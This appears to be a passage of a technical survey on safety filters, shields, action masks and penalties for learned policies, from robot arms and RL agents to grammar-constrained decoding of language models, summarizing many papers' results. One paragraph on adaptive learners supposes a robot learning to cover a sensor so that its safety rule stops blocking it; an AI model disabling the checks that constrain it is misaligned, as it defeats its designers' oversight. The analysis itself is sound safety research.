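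The proof treats p_S as fixed, but a retrained policy moves differently and so reaches different states under the filter. A smaller distance also doesn't guarantee that the policy completes its task.

Simchowitz and colleagues separately support this remedy by proving that, under certain conditions, ordinary imitation avoids severe compounding of errors if the demonstrations are spread out enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on their work and studies exploratory data collection as a remedy.

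The main drawback is that someone has to demonstrate the alternatives and anticipate where corrections will push the robot. If every demonstration goes left or right and the filter pushes the arm upward, the arm may still end up in a position the demonstrations didn't cover. Another option is to train the policy with the filter running, as *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does, so that training includes the corrections.

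### Braking along the planned path

A safety filter can also keep the robot on its intended path and change only its speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a *path-consistent* filter, PACS, for policies that output a sequence of upcoming actions.

PACS turns the sequence into a smooth path. As the arm moves, the filter repeatedly calculates every position a nearby person could reach, given limits on human speed, human acceleration and measurement error. It then checks whether the arm could continue briefly and still stop safely along the path. If the check fails, the arm follows the last stopping motion that passed. This resembles model predictive shielding, with braking along the policy's own path as the fallback.

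Stopping could itself be unfamiliar to a policy trained on continuous movement, so in their real-world tests Römer and colleagues give the network camera images and joint angles but no speeds. A stopped arm then produces much the same input as one moving through the same position.

PACS was tested on a real robot arm that put red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. Each result comes from 30 runs.

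| Filter | Task completed | Completed without breaking the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0% |
| PACS | 80% | 80% |

With a control barrier function filter, which can push the arm sideways, the policy completed the same task in 43 percent of runs. Plots of sample runs show that this filter often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations, where the policy struggled to recover. PACS slowed the arm without moving it off its path. These plots are more direct evidence of covariate shift than the success rates in the InteR-VLA experiment, because they show where the arm went.

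The gap was larger in simulation. Averaged over three tasks with a moving object, success was 69 percent with PACS, 4 percent with the barrier function, and 70 percent with the same arm controller as PACS and no filter. Filtering with PACS therefore barely reduced success. The controller had a larger effect, since a different one without a filter reached 91 percent. Römer and colleagues attribute at least part of that difference to small errors in converting hand positions into joint angles.

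PACS works because people and moving objects usually get out of the way. If a box is in its path, the arm stops in front of it and waits.

### Keeping away from unfamiliar states

A filter can treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains a function B to be positive in states from safe demonstrations and negative elsewhere. B then serves as h in a control barrier function filter.

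The training needs examples of unfamiliar states, but the demonstrations contain none. Castañeda and colleagues create them with two other networks. One estimates how likely each action is in the demonstrations, and the other predicts the state an action leads to. The program picks an unlikely action in a demonstrated state, predicts the state one step later and uses that prediction as an example of an unfamiliar state. The system works from camera images, which it first compresses into a short list of numbers.

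They tested the filter in two simulations, one of a round robot in a room with an obstacle and one of a car in a corridor. They compared it with two simpler filters. One allows only actions that are likely in the demonstrations. The other trains several prediction networks and allows only actions on which the networks roughly agree, since disagreement can be a sign of unfamiliarity. For each simpler filter, the table shows the setting that gave the fewest collisions.

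| Filter | Robot: time in collision | Robot: total correction | Car: time in collision | Car: total correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Likely actions only | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Agreement between networks | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

For the robot, time in collision includes time spent outside the room. The barrier function had the fewest collisions and needed smaller corrections than the filter that allowed only likely actions. One probable reason is that it also considers where an action leads.

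The experiments provide little evidence about whether a learned policy can still complete its task. The filter was applied to simple hand-written controllers that steered straight toward a goal or drove straight ahead, and Castañeda and colleagues did not measure task success. They also note that their training method doesn't guarantee that the system stays in familiar states.

A familiarity filter can conflict with a safety rule. If all the demonstrations follow the same straight line and a box stands on it, the safety rule forbids going forward and the filter forbids going around, so the arm can't reach the basket. This remedy therefore also works best with varied demonstrations.

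Two later methods look for the states in which a particular policy can succeed. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) learns a score for each state and action and uses a recovery filter to steer the policy back toward states where the training data suggest it can finish the task. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) uses a recovery controller to keep a robot arm in the region where its policy performs best.

### Handing over to another controller

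Handing over control requires a signal that the policy is in trouble and a controller that can handle the situation. The filter based on agreement between networks performed poorly, which shows that a handover can fail because of the signal.

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses repetition to decide when to block an action. The default policy, Jev, is a fast model that scores the available actions without reasoning first. A program counts how often Jev has carried out each action in the same observed state. If Jev proposes an action for the third time, the program blocks it, and a slower language model takes over for up to two actions before control returns to Jev.

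In one household task, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. After the handover, the language model opened the microwave and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34. On its own, Jev was still repeating actions at the 100-step limit.

Yu and colleagues also tried two ways to break loops without the language model. The table shows the share of tasks completed in three text-based environments, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model.

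| Response to a third proposal | Household tasks | Map reading | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 77.6% | 39% | 54% |
| Take Jev's next-ranked action | 88.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Remove repeated actions and ask Jev again | 82.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Hand over for up to two actions | 94.8% | 97% | 83% |

In map reading, taking the next-ranked action cut repeats beyond the limit from 5,462 to 42. Handing over left 282 such repeats but solved far more tasks. Preventing repetition helped, but Jev often needed a better plan as well as a different action.

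The timing of the handover probably mattered too. In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues gave another language model control at random moments, for about the same number of actions. Success in map reading was 74 percent with random handovers and 99 percent with handovers after repetition. The random handovers lasted only one action each, so the comparison does not isolate timing.

Repeated proposals can also come too late to serve as a warning. GPT-6-Astra won all 100 cooking games when it controlled every step, but only 83 when it took over after Jev repeated its proposals. In all 17 failures, Jev had already done something irreversible, such as ruining an ingredient.

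Breaking a loop can create new chances for irreversible mistakes. Jev alone lost 3 cooking games through irreversible actions and ran out of steps in 43. With next-ranked replacements, it lost 13 that way and ran out of steps in 21. Some of the games that would have stalled probably continued until Jev ruined the dish.

These were text tasks with no safety rules, so they do not show how a robot would perform after a veto. But a simple fallback is sometimes enough. Simchowitz and colleagues built a test system to be difficult for imitators. Applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the system settled by itself. An aircraft or a balancing robot would need an active fallback.

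### A passing hand and a standing box

The remedies would have different effects depending on whether the arm carrying the sponge met a temporary or a permanent obstacle. The table shows these effects if each remedy works as intended.

| Remedy | A hand crosses the path and leaves | A box stays on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Varied demonstrations with an ordinary filter | The arm may move aside, then continues | The arm goes around |
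| Braking along the path | The arm waits, then continues | The arm waits indefinitely |
| Avoiding unfamiliar states, with direct demonstrations only | The arm waits, then continues | The arm has no permitted way forward |
| Handing over after repeated proposals | The hand may leave before the handover | The second controller has to find a way around |

A designer could combine the first two by braking first and steering around the obstacle only if it is still there after a few seconds. The arm would leave its familiar path only when waiting does not help, but the policy would still need varied demonstrations for those cases. PACS does not yet include the steering stage, and Römer and colleagues suggest replanning around static obstacles as future work.

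## Training a policy with the rules in force

A policy that trains with its rules running gets practice in the states that follow a block. But the network may never learn that the blocked actions are dangerous, or it may rate them highly because a rule always replaced them with safe ones.

### The gradient of a masked policy

An *action mask* lists the actions that the rules permit in the current state. With m(s, a) equal to 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the masked softmax is

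π′(s, a) = m(s, a) · exp(score of a) / sum of m(s, b) · exp(score of b) over all actions b

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work out what this does to the training update. Their example has four actions with a score of 1 each, so without a mask each has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the program draws the first action and the reward is 1. The gradient with respect to the four scores is

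(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

The update raises the first score and lowers the other three. Now suppose a rule forbids the third action. The program replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, and the other three actions each get a probability of 1/3. If the program draws the first action again, the gradient is

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The third entry is zero because the program overwrote the third action's score with a constant. The probabilities stay the same whatever score the network gives that action, so this update provides no information about the score. The score can still drift, because updates to the other actions' scores change parameters that all the actions share.

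Training with the mask applied still gives a valid policy gradient. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's parameters. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The update therefore improves the expected return of π′, the network and the mask together, but not necessarily that of the network alone.

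The argument assumes that the network's parameters do not affect the mask. TurtleBot's confidence threshold violates this assumption because it rejects moves based on the network's probabilities. A small change in the parameters could suddenly allow or forbid a move, and the gradient would not account for that jump.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent had 200 steps to collect resources. It earned 1 point for each unit it harvested and another for each unit it delivered to its base.

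At every step the agent had to pick a square containing a unit it could command. Usually only two squares qualified, so a random pick succeeded 12.5 percent of the time on a 4×4 map but only about 0.35 percent on a 24×24 map. The mask removed squares without a usable unit and invalid attack targets, but the agent could still make some other invalid choices.

Other agents trained without a mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The table shows average returns over four training runs. A return of 40 counted as solving the task.

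| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the largest map, the masked agents earned their first reward after 0.07 percent of training, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 percent for the others. Most agents trained with a penalty stopped choosing invalid squares but did not learn to collect resources. A penalty of 1 point led to a return of zero even on the smallest map. Huang and Ontañón think the penalty discouraged the agents from exploring.

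The agents trained with a mask still collected some resources after the mask was removed, but on the largest map they selected an invalid square about 150 times per game. In µRTS this only wastes time. If the mask had blocked dangerous actions, the same policy would have been unsafe without it.

Huang and Ontañón also tested a mismatched version, which draws actions from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. In the four-action example, this lowers the third action's score even though the program could not have drawn that action. On the smallest map, these agents earned 59.6 by crossing the map for extra resources. But their policies changed far more between updates. On the largest map, they needed 49 percent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 percent for the correctly masked agents.

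### How training without masks suppresses useful actions

Training without a mask goes badly partly because random choices rarely succeed on a large map. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second reason, using the example of a corridor with a staircase at the end. The action "descend" achieves nothing in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. Because the network uses the same parameters in both places, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it.

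The analysis assumes that the score of action a in state s is φ(s) · w_a, where φ(s) is a list of features that describe the state and w_a is a list of weights for the action. An update in the corridor shifts w_a along the corridor's features, so its effect on the staircase score depends on how much the corridor's features overlap with the staircase's.

Suppose the features are (1, 0) in the corridor and (0.8, 0.6) at the staircase, which gives an overlap of 0.8. Each update that lowers the score for "descend" by 0.1 in the corridor also lowers it by 0.08 at the staircase. After 50 such updates, the staircase score has fallen by 4.

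Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, if all n actions start out equally likely and the score of an action has fallen by K in a state the agent has not visited, its probability there is at most

e^(−K) / n

With 43 actions, the probability of "descend" starts at 1/43, or about 0.023, and a fall of 4 in its score reduces it to at most about 0.0004. Each update's changes to the 43 scores add up to zero, so the average score at the staircase stays the same and the sum in the softmax's denominator cannot fall below its starting value. Meanwhile, the term for "descend" shrinks by a factor of e^4, or about 55.

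The proof requires the features to overlap and the invalid action to be worse than some valid one in every state the agent visits. The second condition holds for actions that do nothing, but it may not hold for actions that a safety rule forbids. A forbidden shortcut can yield more reward than the permitted route, and training without a mask would then make the policy more likely to take the shortcut.

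A common remedy is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the choice of action random. It stops an action's probability from falling to zero, but it also makes the agent waste more steps on useless actions.

Zabounidis and colleagues observed the predicted suppression in Craftax, a game with 43 actions in which the agent crafts tools and explores dungeons. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million, which kept the agent out of the deeper levels. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

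The agents trained without a mask eventually recovered. The table shows the final returns of the largest network.

| Training | Test with the true mask | Test without the true mask |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask, and learning to predict it | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The mask's final advantage was only 1.7 points, far less than in µRTS. Two smaller networks gained 1.6 and 3.5 points from it. So with enough training, the main benefit of a mask may be faster learning.

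The policy trained with a mask failed completely when the mask was removed. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's features. Because the mask already blocked "descend" in states where it does not work, the network did not have to learn to distinguish those states from states where it does. The features of the two kinds of state had a correlation of about 0.8 or more throughout training.

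The remedy adds outputs that predict which actions are valid and trains them on the true mask. This lowered the correlation to about 0.4. When the true mask is unavailable, the program uses the predicted one. The predictions were 99 percent accurate, but some errors mattered more than others, so the training method in the table gives more weight to errors that would change the policy's behavior. A standard method without this weighting reached only 21.2 with predicted masks.

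A policy can use a predicted mask when it no longer has information about which actions the game allows. The mask is a poor substitute for a safety rule because, like the policy, it is learned and can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

### Which action gets the credit

With a mask, the action the policy selects is the one that runs. When a shield replaces the selected action, the training program must credit the reward to either the selected action or its replacement.

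Suppose a robot at the edge of a cliff proposes "forward", the shield substitutes "left", and the robot receives a reward of 1. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues always credits "left" with this reward. They offer two update rules for "forward", which assign it either a punishment or the same reward as "left". The table shows the estimated values after many repetitions, with a punishment of −1 and no later rewards.

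| Update rule | Value of "forward" | Value of "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the proposed action | −1 | 1 |
| Give it the reward of the executed action | 1 | 1 |

The shield has to stay on after training in both cases. If the program punishes unsafe proposals, the robot usually learns to avoid them, but the final policy may still contain some. For example, the robot may never have proposed "forward" at some other cliff, and so never been punished for it there. If the program shares the reward, an unsafe proposal earns the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, so even an optimal policy may contain unsafe proposals. With the shield off, the robot in the example could drive over the edge.

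Policy-gradient methods must also credit either the action the policy proposed or the one the shield executed. If the program treats the shield as part of the environment, it should credit the proposed action. Suppose the policy proposes "forward" with probability 0.6 and "left" with probability 0.4, and the shield always executes "left". The proposal doesn't affect the reward, so the correct gradient is zero, and crediting the proposed action gives zero on average. If the program instead credits "left" every time, as though the policy had drawn it, a positive reward teaches the robot the safe action, but a negative reward pushes the policy toward "forward".

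Alshiekh and colleagues argue that any algorithm that converges in an ordinary Markov decision process also converges with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. This requires the learner to receive the shield's state as input. If a rule limits how long a robot may stay on a bomb, for example, the input must include how many steps the robot has already been there. The shield must also choose replacement actions with fixed probabilities. If a programmer changes the replacement halfway through training, the robot is then learning in a different environment.

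### What shielded learners achieved

Alshiekh and colleagues present most of their learning results as curves, with few exact figures. In a 9×9 grid world, a robot had to visit colored regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for too long. A robot trained without a shield, but with a large penalty for unsafe actions, never reached the highest reward. A robot that had a shield and proposed a ranked list of three actions did reach it, and learned faster. Whenever the shield overruled a proposal, the program could update at least two values at once if the robot had proposed one action, and up to four if it had proposed three.

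In another test, a car had to drive clockwise around a block in a 480×480-pixel scene. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield and no punishment for corrected actions, it learned faster and never crashed.

The effects were smaller in other experiments. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but did not change how well the agent learned to score. In the water tank, controllers with and without a shield all learned the most energy-efficient policy, but the shielded ones learned it significantly sooner.

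These tests support using a shield during training, since it prevented accidents and never lowered performance. But the shield was also on during evaluation, so the tests do not show what the networks had learned about safety.

### Learners that ignore a block and learners that adapt

Some learning algorithms choose actions as though no rule will ever change them, while others account for the changes. The difference comes from how they estimate the value of the next state.

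Suppose a robot can take a long road for 6 points or cross a bridge for 10. A rule sends it back from the bridge with 0 points whenever a boat is coming, which happens on nine visits out of ten. The robot's input doesn't show whether a boat is coming, so the bridge is worth 1 point on average and the long road is better.

Q-learning and SARSA both update the value of an action toward its reward r plus the value of what follows:

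Q-learning: r + γ · (highest value of any action in the next state)

SARSA: r + γ · (value of the action that comes next)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and the example sets it to 1. Suppose the program credits the reward to the action that the robot executed. "Forward" earns 10 every time the robot executes it, so its value is 10. Q-learning uses this as the value of the bridge and keeps sending the robot there. SARSA averages over what the robot did next, which was "forward" once and "back" nine times, so it estimates the bridge's value at 1 and learns to take the long road.

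| Learner | Value of the bridge | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, crediting the executed action | 10 | Bridge |
| Q-learning, crediting the proposed action | 1 | Long road |
| SARSA, crediting and following the executed action | 1 | Long road |
| SARSA, crediting the executed action but following the proposed one | 10 | Bridge |

How an algorithm responds to the rule therefore depends on both the type of algorithm and which action the program records. A policy-gradient method that credits proposed actions with the returns that followed would also adapt, because those returns include the trips on which the rule sent the robot back.

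Adapting earns more reward here, but it also creates an incentive to interfere with the rule. Suppose the robot can push a crate in front of the boat sensor. The bridge would then be worth 10 on every visit, so a learner that adapts could discover that covering the sensor earns more reward. A learner that ignores blocks already values the bridge at 10, so it would expect no gain from covering the sensor. A designer may prefer this learner, even though it wastes trips, if one that adapts could learn to disable the rule.

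### Policies that come to depend on their filter

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) measured how well a policy drives when its safety filter is switched off after training. Their filter corrects a car's steering angle to keep the car clear of obstacles. In simulation, they trained one policy on an empty road, one among pedestrians standing in the road, and one among pedestrians with the filter on. They then tested each policy among pedestrians, in 200 drives with the filter off and 200 with it on.

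| Training | Hit an obstacle, filter off | Hit an obstacle, filter on | Track completed, filter off | Track completed, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, no filter | 99.5% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 98.8% |
| Obstacles, no filter | 8.5% | 0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Obstacles and filter | 44% | 0% | 62.4% | 100% |

With the filter off, the policy trained with it hit obstacles about five times as often as the policy trained among obstacles without it. When the researchers moved the obstacles slightly, the rate rose to 60 percent for the policy trained with the filter and 34 percent for the other. Both policies still avoided every obstacle with the filter on.

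Training with the filter was much safer, however. The car hit an obstacle only three times during training. The paper gives the length of training as both 6,000 and 60,000 episodes, so the collision rate with the filter is unclear. Without the filter, the rate fell from 80 percent of episodes to 47 percent. The policy also collected 28 percent more reward during training with the filter, since fewer episodes ended early in a crash.

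The filter also made the car hit the curb more often, because it turned the car away from obstacles regardless of where the edge of the road was. By the end of training, the car hit the curb in 30 percent of episodes with the filter and in 8 percent without it.

In the tests with the filter on, both policies trained among obstacles completed every drive, so training with the filter brought no measurable gain in final performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* reports a large gain in a harder task, where two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 meter field each try to cross the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

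The researchers first trained a safety filter and then trained policies with it running. The policies received no description of the filter and no penalty when it corrected them. The researchers compared them with policies trained by four other methods, testing those policies both without a filter and with the same filter added after training. The table shows results from simulated games against all the competing versions.

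| Training | Wins, no filter | Wins, with filter | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Limit on violations | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |
| Filter on during training | – | 76.5% | – | 90.0% |

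Adding the filter after training made every policy safer but changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding it lowered the win rate for three of the four methods. The win rate of policies whose training episodes ended at a violation fell from 68.1 to 46.0 percent, while policies trained with the filter had a win rate of 77.5 percent.

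According to the researchers, the other policies repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states, so the filter keeps interrupting them, while policies trained with the filter learn tactics that need fewer corrections. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers report no count of corrections to confirm it. They also report no test of the filter-trained policies with the filter off, so it is unknown how much those policies depend on the filter.

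They also prove that, if both players use perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies in the original game. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and changes no safe one. The learned filter was not perfect, since a tenth of the games still included a violation.

The two experiments may have produced different results because their tasks differ. A car avoiding stationary pedestrians loses little when a filter corrects its steering, but a robot facing an opponent can lose the game during one awkward correction.

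### Building the filter into the policy

Sometimes a designer cannot keep the filter after training. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, consider teams of robots that cross the same space. The filter needs the position and proposed action of every robot, and the number of constraints grows with the square of the team size. For 20 robots, the filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for a policy that runs separately on each robot.

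The credit problem shows up when the filter is switched off. Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed to 1. Proposals of 1, 2 and 3 all run as 1 and earn the same reward. A *critic*, a network that estimates the value of actions, may then give a speed of 3 the same value as a speed of 1, or even a higher value if going faster was better at every speed below 1.

Gadipudi and colleagues therefore use a method called *implicit Q-learning*, which trains the critic only on actions that the robots executed. The policy learns to imitate those actions, with more weight on the ones that did better than expected.

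The data still contains few near-collisions, because the filter kept the robots out of them. The program therefore generates such states artificially, so no robot has to enter a dangerous one. For each state, it takes the action of a simple controller that heads for the goal, passes that action through the filter, and trains the policy to imitate the corrected action. Training the policy to reproduce the filter's output is called *distillation* here.

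The researchers tested each part separately, with the filter off. They trained the policies with three robots and four obstacles. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard training method that also learns a critic. Each cell gives the share of episodes with a collision and, in parentheses, the share of robots that reached their goals.

| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
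| SAC | 98.3% (100%) | 100% (99.7%) |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% (99.9%) | 100% (99.9%) |
| SAC and distillation | 0% (95.4%) | 13.0% (99.6%) |
| Distillation alone | 0% (93.2%) | 2.0% (92.6%) |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% (93.4%) | 7.0% (99.6%) |

Learning only from executed actions prevented most collisions in the familiar setting but none in the crowded one. Distillation had a larger effect. Used alone, it produced the safest version with 16 robots, but fewer robots reached their goals because the policy could only copy the simple controller and had no reward to help it improve on that controller.

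Gadipudi and colleagues also bound how far the policy can enter the safety margin. As in a control barrier function filter, h measures the distance to the edge of the safe region, and α determines how fast h may fall. Let ν be the amount by which the policy's action exceeds the permitted rate. For robots that set their velocity directly, each time step of length Δt satisfies

next h ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h − Δt · ν

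If ν never exceeds some limit ν_max and the robot starts in the safe region, h never falls below −ν_max/α, so small errors do not add up over time. For example, if α is 2 per second and ν_max is 0.1 meters per second, the robot enters the margin by at most 5 centimeters.

The training loss limits ν only on average and only over the states used for distillation, so the artificial states must cover those the robots will encounter. For robots that control their acceleration, an extra error term can use up most of the margin, so the researchers relied on measurements.

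Policies that used only nearby information had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with up to three robots. Versions that received the whole scene still collided in 7 to 8 percent of episodes in the hardest setting. In tests with up to five real quadrotors flying at once, every robot reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

A distilled policy no longer has separate rules that a person can read or replace. If the designer later adds a no-fly zone, the policy needs more training, whereas a filter would only need another constraint.

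### Rules as rewards and costs

A b-thread can also influence training without blocking anything. Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran b-threads alongside Aurora, the network that sets sending rates, to keep it from crowding out other senders. They wrote a b-thread that blocks a third increase in a row. During training, the program compares each of Aurora's actions with the current blocks. If a b-thread blocks the action, it still runs, but Aurora's reward changes to

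α · (original reward) − Δ

The researchers set α to 0 and the penalty Δ to 4.5, values they found by trial. Penalties below 2 were too weak to change the behavior, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted learning of the main task.

| Measure | Original training | With the b-thread |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that broke the rule | 9–11% | 0.34% |
| Training needed for a good policy | about 3,000 epochs | about 40,000 epochs |

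Both versions eventually earned similar rewards. But a violation rate of 0.34 percent still means more than one violation per 400-step episode. The same b-thread would prevent all of them if it blocked the action at run time.

The b-thread also stores Aurora's recent actions. If the network's input does not include them, the network cannot distinguish a second increase from a third, and may have to avoid increases more often than the rule requires. The same problem arises with a shield whose state the learner does not observe.

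In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) keep rule violations separate from the reward. They trained TurtleBot policies that reached the target about 95 percent of the time but often moved wastefully. Three b-threads describe the unwanted behavior: turning back and forth on the spot, turning more than 180 degrees in one direction, and turning away when the target is straight ahead and the path is clear.

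For each rule k, the program counts how often the policy chooses a blocked action in an episode. Training aims to keep the average count C_k at or below a limit d_k while earning as much reward as possible. It does this by maximizing

average return − sum of λ_k · (C_k − d_k) over all rules k

The weight λ_k is an adjustable penalty that grows while violations exceed the limit and shrinks when they fall below it. Suppose the limit is 2, the average number of violations is 10, and the weight changes by 0.01 times the excess. One update then raises a weight of 0.5 to 0.58. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, but still has to choose the limit and how fast the weight changes.

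Corsi and colleagues found that this standard version was unstable. It tended to reduce exploration along with violations, which produced policies that did poorly at the task. They therefore modified it to protect the reward, and they report that the full method made the robot both safer and better at navigation.

A limit on the average number of violations per episode still allows many violations in a single episode. With a limit of 2, a policy could break the rule 20 times in one episode out of ten and never in the other nine. This may be acceptable for wasted turns but not for collisions.

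Rules also stop being independent of each other when they are enforced as penalties. A new penalty can cause the system to break an old rule, which a new veto cannot do. Suppose a policy has three actions, and the first rule subtracts 4 points from action A.

| Action | Reward | After the first rule | After the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

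The policy learns to choose B. Then another programmer adds a rule that subtracts 3 points from B, and the best choice becomes A, which breaks the first rule. If both rules were vetoes, the system would choose C.

A programmer can use the same b-threads to penalize actions during training and veto them at run time. The penalties should make vetoes less frequent. But they can also distort learning, as they did for the penalized robots in the larger grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues.

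## Rules over language models and their tool calls

A language model is also a learned policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is to add the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the program picks one. When a model works as an *agent*, some of the text it writes consists of *tool calls*, which are requests to run a program, such as a file search or a bank transfer, with the details filled in as arguments. Written rules can apply to single tokens or to whole tool calls.

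### Masking tokens that break a format

Software that reads a model's output often needs an exact format, such as JSON, which stores data in named fields. *Grammar-constrained decoding* enforces the format with an action mask, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. Before each token, a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next, and the program masks all the others. If a field must hold a number, for example, the model can write a digit there but not a letter.

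The mask resembles a shield that looks ahead, because it allows a token only if a valid ending is still possible afterward. But *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that this check doesn't account for how likely the model is to write such an ending.

### How masking distorts the model's preferences

Masking a single choice keeps the probabilities of the remaining options in the same ratio, but masking a sequence of choices may not. Suppose a model starts its output with A 90 percent of the time and with B 10 percent. Without masking, it then reaches a valid ending 1 percent of the time after A and 90 percent of the time after B.

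| Start | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Both together | Share of the model's valid outputs | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

Without the mask, the model starts 90 percent of its outputs with A, but it follows A with a valid ending only once in a hundred times. If the program let the model write freely and kept only the valid outputs, about 9 percent of them would start with A. The mask allows both A and B because each has a valid ending, so 90 percent of outputs still start with A, and the mask then forces the model into the rare valid ending. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) traces the problem to the program committing to a beginning even when its most probable continuations are errors.

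*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five zeros and ones, all equally likely under the model. If a string starts with 0, the grammar allows only zeros after it. This leaves 17 valid strings, so each should appear 1/17 of the time, but with masking, 00000 appears half the time.

### Correcting the distortion

*Grammar-aligned decoding* tries to reproduce the model's own distribution over valid outputs. *AdapTrack* (2025) expresses the goal as a ratio. If the model gives one valid output twice the probability of another, the first should appear twice as often.

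The simplest method is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs. In the example with A and B, this takes about ten attempts for each valid output, and a stricter grammar can require far more.

Another method multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from that token without constraints, would produce a valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains this chance, called *expected future grammaticality*. In the example, it is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, which gives the correct shares. But these numbers are normally unknown, and computing them exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations.

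An algorithm called ASAp uses samples to estimate the probability that each allowed beginning leads to a valid output. It starts each estimate at 1 and lowers it whenever a sample reveals an invalid continuation. Suppose the first sample reveals that, after A, the model would write a forbidden token 60 percent of the time. The estimate for A falls from 1 to 0.4, and the chance that the next sample begins with A falls from 90 to 78 percent. According to the same paper, ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

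*GrammarRL* instead trains the model while enforcing the grammar and rewards it for complete outputs. In principle, the model can then learn to avoid beginnings that force it into a poor ending.

### What masking does to the quality of answers

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning stay the same. The correct answer must also satisfy the constraint. Its probability with masking is

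P(correct answer without masking) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Here Z_t is the total probability of the tokens allowed at step t as the model generates the correct answer. Each Z_t is at most 1, so dividing by these values cannot lower the probability.

This is compatible with the distortion. Suppose A and B each have one valid ending, and the ending after B gives the correct answer. The model writes the correct answer 9 percent of the time without a mask and 10 percent of the time with one, so masking helps slightly. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again would raise the rate to 91 percent.

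Nguyen and colleagues tested masking on a task that asks for the last letters of several names. One model reasoned freely, and a second extracted the answer from the first model's reasoning. Masking the second model's output raised accuracy for all six models compared, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that masking slightly lowered the accuracy of six open-weight models on problems in math, science and logic. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the models reasoned freely before formatting the answer.

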